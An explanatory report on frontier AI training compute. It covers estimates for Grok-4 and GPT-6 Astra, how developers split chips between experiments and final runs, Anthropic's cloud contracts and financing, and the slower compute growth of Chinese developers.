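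xAI did it by concentrating its chips. It trained Grok-4 at Colossus, a data centre in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis that SpaceX has since rented to Anthropic. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* puts the site at over 200,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which 200,000 H100s could supply in 51 days. At the end of 2024, xAI's whole fleet was only about half the size of OpenAI's. To train a model on this scale, it had to give a single run a much larger share of its chips, which is easier for a company with fewer customers to serve.

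Most of the additional work for Grok-4 went into reinforcement learning. xAI said that it used ten times as much compute for this stage as it had for Grok-3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. That brought reinforcement learning level with pre-training, which TBPN Digest calls a first for the industry. If pre-training stayed the same size, total compute should have risen about 1.8x:

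(1 + 1) / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.8

A rise of 1.8x is hard to reconcile with 9%. xAI may have been comparing chip time, which would explain part of the difference. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating text and perform fewer useful operations per hour than in pre-training, so a stage that takes as many chip-hours as pre-training can add far fewer FLOP.

The two estimates for Grok-4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, are hard to reconcile. To do that much computation in that time, the chips would have had to sustain about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. Large runs usually manage 30–50%, and reinforcement learning should have lowered the average. At 30–50%, the run comes to between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the estimate for Grok-3. xAI may have done some of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which would resolve the conflict. Epoch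 AI itself warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is large.

Chip-hours give a fairer comparison with OpenAI, because they don't require a guess about utilization. Grok-4 used 246 million chip-hours, about a third more than the central estimate of 185 million for GPT-4.5, which has a range of 86 million to 396 million. xAI may have had the largest run in mid-2025, but its lead over OpenAI, if it had one, was probably much smaller than the nearly eightfold gap in the table.

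### Falling returns or late clusters

Training runs also grew more slowly than before at most of the other developers. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. Even tripling over that period would be growth of only about 1.6x a year. There have been two competing explanations since late 2024. One is that returns to pre-training had fallen, so larger runs were no longer worth the cost. The other is that developers still wanted larger runs but did not yet have the clusters for them.

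The reception of GPT-4.5 is the main evidence for falling returns. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Similarly, xAI pre-trained Grok-4 on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result while its rivals had better algorithms.

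Neither case shows that the scaling trend broke. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow tested the trend with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Since Meta's methods changed little in that time, differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect their compute. tmychow then predicted GPT-4.5's scores by extending the trend to ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the predictions.

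However, this test has two weaknesses. GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, so some of its improvement probably came from better methods, but the comparison attributes all of it to compute. Meta also distilled at least the smallest Llama model from larger ones, which raises the scores at the bottom of the range. That flattens the trend and makes the predicted score easier to reach. The result is evidence against a collapse in returns, but it doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

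The hardware shortage is easier to quantify. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the old trend. You estimates that such a run takes at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run could have occupied around half of them for three months, which he calls "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed chips for experiments and customers. OpenAI would also have had to spread the run over several sites, since Colossus was probably the only data centre large enough to host it alone.

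You also points out that the old pace could not have lasted. A hundredfold increase every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. Spreading the same increase over three years requires growth of about 4.6x a year, which is still ambitious.

A lack of chips explains why OpenAI didn't train GPT-5 with 10²⁷ FLOP, but not why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI already had enough chips to train GPT-4.5 in 2024, and its stock grew about fourfold over the following year. It could have repeated a run of that size but used the capacity for something else. Epoch AI's analysis offers a better explanation, that another FLOP of post-training had become worth more than another FLOP of pre-training. The evidence that returns to pre-training fell in absolute terms, and not only relative to post-training, is much weaker.

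The advantage of post-training was also likely to be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, after which tripling it would double the compute of the whole run. Grok-4 used equal amounts of the two in July 2025, about ten months after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore predicted that total training compute would start growing again and that GPT-6 would probably take more than GPT-4.5.

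### What is known about the 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trained the model on its largest cluster to date, more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, which cites Axios. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is the number of GPUs multiplied by the training time and a rate of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so it isn't independent evidence of the run's size.

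These reports give no FLOP estimate. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no amounts. If the chips were GB200s, the type on which Infobae bases its power estimate for OpenAI's next run, 100,000 of them running at 16-bit speed for 90 to 120 days would perform roughly 4 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower figure assumes 20% utilization, which might result from heavy use of reinforcement learning, and the higher one assumes 40%. The total would be lower if OpenAI used slower chips.

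On these assumptions, the compute of OpenAI's largest run has grown 2.3x to 3.0x a year since GPT-4, compared with a fitted rate of 5.3x a year for its models up to May 2024. Epoch AI was probably right to predict that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The larger run came once OpenAI had a larger cluster, as the hardware explanation implies. However, it provides little evidence about returns to pre-training unless OpenAI reveals how much of the training time went to pre-training.

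Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs. He gave no start date or duration, so the figure can't be converted into a compute forecast.

Even less is known about the other developers' 2026 models. According to the consultancy Timewell, Grok-4.6 has 1.5 trillion parameters and the same base model as Grok-4.5, and its improvements came from post-training. Its training compute can't be estimated from this because the numbers of active parameters and training tokens are missing. Anthropic's S-1 gives the company's spending on compute but doesn't break it down by model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so its largest run may be smaller than it could afford. There is no information from which to calculate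 a figure for Google or Meta.

### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs take a small part of the compute that developers spend on R&D. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

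| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion, including internal use | At most $2.38 billion | Unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
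| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The shares in the last column for MiniMax and Z.ai are based on 12 months of spending, while the dollar figures cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai. The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which based them on press reports.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of each released model into dollars. They divided by the speed of an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, allowed for utilization of 15–35% in pre-training and less in reinforcement learning, and applied a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each period's spending to the models released a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's training months before releasing it.

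MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares, but this figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Z.ai's share doesn't fit that expectation, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

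OpenAI's 9.6% also depends on how many years the company spread its research compute costs over. OpenAI reportedly recorded $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%. GPT-4.5 alone probably accounted for most of the roughly $480 million spent on final runs.

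These are all shares of spending. Experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting than final runs do, so they keep chips less busy. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

Anthropic's compute spending has shifted from customers toward research and other internal uses. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill, and free use of Claude took at most another $640 million, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models, about 4.9 times the figure for a year earlier. The cost of serving customers grew 2.3x over the same period.

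The research share in these accounts looks larger than it otherwise would for two reasons. The $5.93 billion includes staff use of Claude for ordinary work. Anthropic also says that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so with more chips it would probably have spent more on serving customers.

### OpenAI's fleet and its largest run

The table uses the identity that links a fleet to a run to compare OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with GPT-6 Astra. It takes the middle of the range for each run's chips and duration, and assumes that OpenAI trained Astra in 2026 on GB200s, each counted as 2.53 H100e. The mid-2024 fleet is an interpolation between Epoch AI's estimates for the ends of 2023 and 2024.

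| | GPT-4.5, mid-2024 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet | 200,000 H100e | At least 1.74 million H100e | At least 8.7x |
| Share given to the run | 32% | At most 15% | Less than 0.5x |
| Chips in the run | 63,000 H100e | 253,000 H100e | 4.0x |
| Duration | 122 days | 104 days | 0.85x |
| Compute, at equal utilization | | | 3.4x |

The fleet grew at least 8.7-fold, but the largest run grew only about 3.4-fold because the share of chips used for the largest run fell by more than half and the run was slightly shorter. Given the range of chip counts, GPT-4.5 could have used 20% to 50% of the fleet. Even 20% would be a higher share than Astra's.

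The gap was even wider for GPT-5. If OpenAI trained it around the first half of 2025, the company's fleet had grown about fourfold since GPT-4.5, while the final run used less compute. The product of the share of the fleet used, the run's duration and utilization must then have fallen by more than a factor of four. Inferring the size of OpenAI's fleet from its flagship models would therefore have wrongly suggested that the fleet was shrinking.

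Growth in a developer's chip fleet reflects its research effort better than growth in the training compute of its released models. Experiments use the same chips as final training runs and take several times as much of the budget, so the compute of released models leaves out most of a developer's research. The same is true of companies that follow the leaders. Epoch AI concludes from MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending on experiments that companies still need to run experiments when they copy others' ideas.

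A developer's total compute is still an imperfect measure of its research compute, since some of it serves customers. OpenAI's total cloud spending rose 2.4x in 2025, while its projected R&D compute spending rose only 1.8x. Anthropic's total compute spending rose 3.8x between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the part for training, research and internal use rose about 4.9x. Total spending therefore overstated the growth of research spending at OpenAI and understated it at Anthropic, in both cases by a factor of about 1.3. The compute of OpenAI's largest new run would have wrongly suggested that its research spending fell.

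## How money, chips and cloud contracts shape growth

Developers increase training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. The leading US developers can all get faster chips at roughly the same time, and runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, so lasting differences in growth come mostly from the number of chips. That number depends on how much money a developer has, which contracts it signed a year or more earlier, and who else has a claim to the same hardware.

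### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors to measure how much it contributed to the growth of the ten largest models since 2018.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Training compute | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

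The first three rows multiply to only 3.6x, because different models lack different data. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year, close to the direct estimate. To find each factor's contribution, Epoch AI compares the logarithms of the growth rates. For the number of chips, this is:

ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) ≈ 0.41

By the same calculation, longer training runs contributed about 33% of the growth and faster chips about 27%. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth. Utilization may have risen by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the calculation.

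Chip speed affects how much compute a developer has more than how fast that compute grows. A developer that relies on slower chips, such as Amazon's Trainium2, needs more of them, but those chips also improve with each generation. Any developer can train for longer, but if training time grows 1.53x a year, runs would go from 100 days to a full year in about three years. Once training time stops growing, the number of chips has to grow about 3x a year instead of 1.69x to keep training compute growing at 4.17x a year.

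OpenAI may already be in this position, since GPT-6 Astra's training run was probably slightly shorter than GPT-4.5's. If Astra was trained on GB200s, OpenAI used about 1.6 times as many chips as it did for GPT-4.5, and each chip was about 2.5 times as fast. In that case, most of the increase in training compute came from faster chips, which competitors could also buy.

### Investors who are also suppliers

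OpenAI and Anthropic needed far more computing power than their early revenue could pay for, and both got money from companies that sell it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Contrary Research, and became its main cloud supplier. OpenAI has since added others, including Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors also describes a credit line from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google is also both an investor and a supplier. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia offered to invest up to $15 billion between them,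 and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

These deals let a developer order capacity before its customers can pay for it. They also influence which chips it uses and make it dependent on competitors. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first. This has already happened to some extent. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic needs, and the company has had to buy from others at higher cost.

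Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can draw on their parents' profits, so they don't have to persuade investors to fund each expansion. But this money has limits. Epoch AI finds that capital expenditure at the largest cloud and internet companies has been growing about 70% a year, well below the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for its expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

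### From revenue to contracts to capacity

Anthropic's accounts show how long it takes to turn revenue into computing capacity. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it made most of its bookings for the third quarter of 2026 in the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue totalled $2.6 billion. By the time the capacity arrived, its quarterly revenue was $17 billion.

A developer has to guess future demand when it signs a compute contract. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much hurts its margins, while buying too little drives customers to competitors. Anthropic bought too little, and its customers ran into usage limits and outages in early 2026. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

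In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on more expensive short-term capacity, about half of its compute bill. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to this capacity and a $2.0 billion donation-matching charge.

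The premium also means Anthropic's capacity grew more slowly than its spending. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per unit and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter, its third-quarter capacity would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-term prices. That is a third more than in the second quarter, while the actual bill rose 77%.

Anthropic has responded by signing much larger contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company disclosed commitments of about $895 billion in early November, and that the total was $900.9 billion in a filing eight days later. Nearly all of the money is for compute and infrastructure. The table shows the largest contracts with named suppliers, based on Tom's Hardware's reading of the original filing and updated figures in Hindustan Times.

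| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | $121 billion | To 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
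| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033 | On a breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure its site |

The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is a better guide to how fast Anthropic will grow than the $900.9 billion total, which includes payments until 2045. Anthropic's compute expenses in the previous 12 months were about $21.8 billion, so existing contracts already imply that its compute spending will grow about 3.2x. That figure is approximate because payments and expenses don't fall on exactly the same dates, and more short-term purchases would raise it.

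Growth after 2027 is less certain. About $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site, or include a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that is due before October 2027.

To reduce the risk of misjudging demand, Anthropic plans to use Anthropic Direct to commit to buildings and power early and to chips later. Sites and power take longest to obtain, so the company can wait to order chips until it knows more.

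### Whether financing limits growth

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its evidence is a $50 billion infrastructure programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

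Most of the money, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows this money from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and investors can claim the chips if the payments stop. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and lease their capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

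Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. The largest part of that pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion Broadcom doesn't guarantee. Investors in the $4.5 billion are also repaid last, so the guarantee itself lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. Epoch AI sees the $4.5 billion as evidence that investors will lend against Anthropic's future payments even without a guarantee.

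That is only 13% of the chip debt, however, so the financing depends heavily on suppliers. A newer $63 billion deal follows the same pattern. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs are riskier collateral than Nvidia chips because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

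Critics also doubt that Anthropic's revenue will keep up with its contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, while many of its commitments are fixed. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year and grew more slowly than in the previous quarter.

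Some people in the industry already see money as the main constraint. When The Information introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, it described capital rather than compute as the emerging bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The three cloud companies on the panel have to raise large sums before they can deliver anything. Musk claimed in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres, but he has an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with them.

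Epoch AI's argument has held up well for Anthropic. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Because it pays a premium for short-term capacity despite having that much money, it is short of chips rather than funds. In November, its stock market listing and a share sale to suppliers raised another $107.3 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

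But Anthropic is a favourable case because its revenue was growing exceptionally fast. A developer with slower sales growth or no wealthy supplier behind it could run out of financing much sooner. Financing could also limit Anthropic indirectly, through the smaller cloud companies that have promised it capacity, and Anthropic lists this among its risks.

### How Google, Meta and SpaceX divide their chips

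For an AI lab inside a larger company, growth depends on the parent's fleet and on the lab's share of it:

lab's growth = parent's fleet growth × new share / old share

If Google's chip fleet tripled in a year while DeepMind's share of it fell from 46% to 40%, DeepMind's compute would grow 2.6x. If its share rose to 55% instead, its compute would grow 3.6x. Even taking every chip in the current fleet would give DeepMind only a one-time increase of about 2.2x, equal to seven months of growth at 4x a year.

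Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. That share serves outside customers, but it also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses, which counts towards DeepMind's compute. DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other internal uses. DeepMind's total therefore exceeds half of Google's compute only if Gemini uses more compute in the cloud business than those internal uses do. Epoch AI's Josh You thinks it probably uses less.

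Google also can't easily move chips it has rented out back to DeepMind, since its contract with Anthropic runs until 2033. In the short term, each chip it rents out is one DeepMind can't use, but the effect on DeepMind over several years is less clear because cloud revenue helps pay for more chips. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $147 billion at the listing price, so it profits when its competitor grows.

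Third-party estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about evenly between recommendation systems and frontier AI. Moving chips to the AI lab could reduce the revenue that pays for them. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% increase in time spent on Instagram videos, and Josh You thinks larger recommendation systems could be adding tens of billions of dollars to its annual revenue. Since late 2025, Meta has signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which allow its lab to grow without taking chips from advertising.

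SpaceX made the opposite choice when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Computing power at its two Colossus sites grew 2.5x in the first half of 2026, but the amount left for SpaceXAI only doubled. Unless SpaceX added more chips, Google's rental from October would leave SpaceXAI with about 840,000 H100e, 1.5x as much as at the end of 2025.

Colossus 1 added about 24% to Anthropic's end-of-2025 fleet within months. The chips were already installed, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for a new data centre.

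The first agreement, under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later agreements bring the payments to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. At the full rate, the rent could pay for about one new gigawatt a year, before SpaceX's running costs. SpaceX has given up some of its lab's growth in 2026 for money that could speed up that growth later, if it spends the money on chips and keeps them for the lab.

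SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its rental contracts, according to WIRED. It can also take the chips back, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's growth would suffer if SpaceX did so before other capacity arrived. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic will leave instead, since this is probably its most expensive capacity.

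### Chip production, power and installation

A developer with enough money still has to wait for someone to make the chips and install them. By one estimate (You), manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating by then if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. In May 2025, CoreWeave said installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

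A constant delay between the sale and installation of chips makes the operating fleet smaller but doesn't change its growth rate. Cutting the delay gives a one-time gain. If cumulative chip sales triple every year, installing chips two months sooner increases the operating fleet by a factor of 3^(2/12), or about 20%. A developer whose supplier falls two months behind loses a similar share, which can noticeably slow its growth that year.

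Power is harder to add quickly because a usable site needs permits and a large grid connection, and few places have both. This is one reason Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites involve several developers, who can build in parallel. InterCapital lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, together about six times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. But the Google and Broadcom capacity is spread over 2027 to 2031, so it is hard to infer growth in any one year from the contracts.

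In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres to the grid, according to IBTimes UK. Some developers may generate their own power. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this.

### When the largest developers run out of room

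So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute because most of that supply went to others. You puts their combined share at 15–20% at the end of 2025. He gives a simple illustration of how long this could continue. Two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. After t years, their share is:

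share = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Years | Two developers' share | Everyone else's growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6x |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4x |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1x |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3x |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% after 5.6 years, or in mid-2031 counting from the end of 2025. In practice the limit would come earlier, because after about 4.8 years everyone else's compute would have to start shrinking. Google, Meta and the rest of the world would have to give up chips they already had or retire old ones without replacing them.

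The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the fast-growing group were the five largest developers, with a combined 40% of world supply, it would reach 100% in 3.2 years. World supply may also grow by less than 3x a year. With spending growing 70% a year and chips giving about 30% more computing per dollar each year, the amount of new computing power added grows only 2.2x a year. You expects total capacity to grow 2x to 3x a year. At 2.5x, the two developers would reach 100% in 3.4 years.

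Long contracts already cover much of the remaining compute. You thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026. Higher prices would slow both companies before they reached any physical limit.

Once the largest developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can keep growing 4x a year only if the world total does too. Purchases of computing power would then have to quadruple each year. If each dollar buys 30% more computing each year, spending would have to roughly triple. Josh You expects AI capital expenditure to be about $1 trillion in 2027, or around 1% of world output. Tripling it every year would bring it to $27 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of world output today. He therefore expects growth to slow within a few years unless AI itself greatly speeds up the economy. A single developer's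 compute could still grow 4x a year after that, but only by taking compute from the others.

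## Chinese developers under chip restrictions

The training compute of leading Chinese language models has grown by about 3x a year since late 2021, compared with 4–5x for models from other countries. In mid-2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, were probably still training models with no more compute than GPT-4 used, while GPT-6 Astra used tens of times as much. US export controls explain part of this difference, but the slowdown began before the controls did. Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only months on benchmarks.

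### Growth to January 2025

Epoch AI compared Chinese and non-Chinese language models using data from 7 January 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in China. In each group, it kept only the models that ranked among the ten largest at release, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

| Growth per year since late 2021 | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
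| Ten largest, Epoch AI's preferred fit | 2.9x | 4.8x |
| Ten largest, best fit by one statistical criterion | 3.5x | 4.3x |
| Largest model only | 3.1x | 4.2x |

Growth was slower in China in every version, but the difference ranges from about 1.2x to 1.7x a year. The periods also don't match exactly, because the growth rate in the preferred Chinese trend changes in October 2021. The preferred trend for other countries has a single rate, 4.8x a year, which also reflects earlier years.

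Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models would need about two years of growth at 2.9x a year to reach the level the other trend was at in January 2025, which implies a gap of about 8-fold (2.9²). If both trends had continued for another 18 months, the gap would have widened to about 18-fold, or to about 10-fold at the faster Chinese rate of 3.5x a year.

### DeepSeek-V3's compute and its $5.6 million run

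DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented large Chinese run. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek also reports that pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would supply 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the two methods agree if utilization was about 35%.

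However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the run achieved only about 17% of the chip's peak 8-bit throughput. An outsider who knew the number format and assumed the usual 30–50% utilization would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9.

The reported figures are also plausible for a model of this kind. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas, the model's design and a rule of thumb for the amount of data to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

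DeepSeek-V3's well-known training cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours, including later training stages, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff and the training of other models, including a reasoning model from the R1 series that DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training can hardly include the compute used to create that reasoning model.

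Final runs took 12% to 23% of R&D compute at Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, a $5.6 million run would correspond to $25–45 million of R&D compute. DeepSeek hasn't published its share, so this only indicates the likely scale of what the $5.6 million figure leaves out.

### The largest runs to mid-2026

The figures in this table for Qwen, Doubao, Pangu, DeepSeek-V2 and every GLM model except GLM-5 come from Epoch AI. The other figures come from applying the standard formula to the developers' own numbers, and they cover only pre-training.

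| Developer | Model | Date | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (from benchmark scores) |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
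| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 4–8 × 10²⁴ (tokens assumed) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1–2 × 10²⁵ (tokens assumed) |

The training-compute estimate for GLM-4-Plus is probably too high, because the benchmark method tends to overestimate compute for efficient developers. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method's estimate was 1.9 times the true figure.

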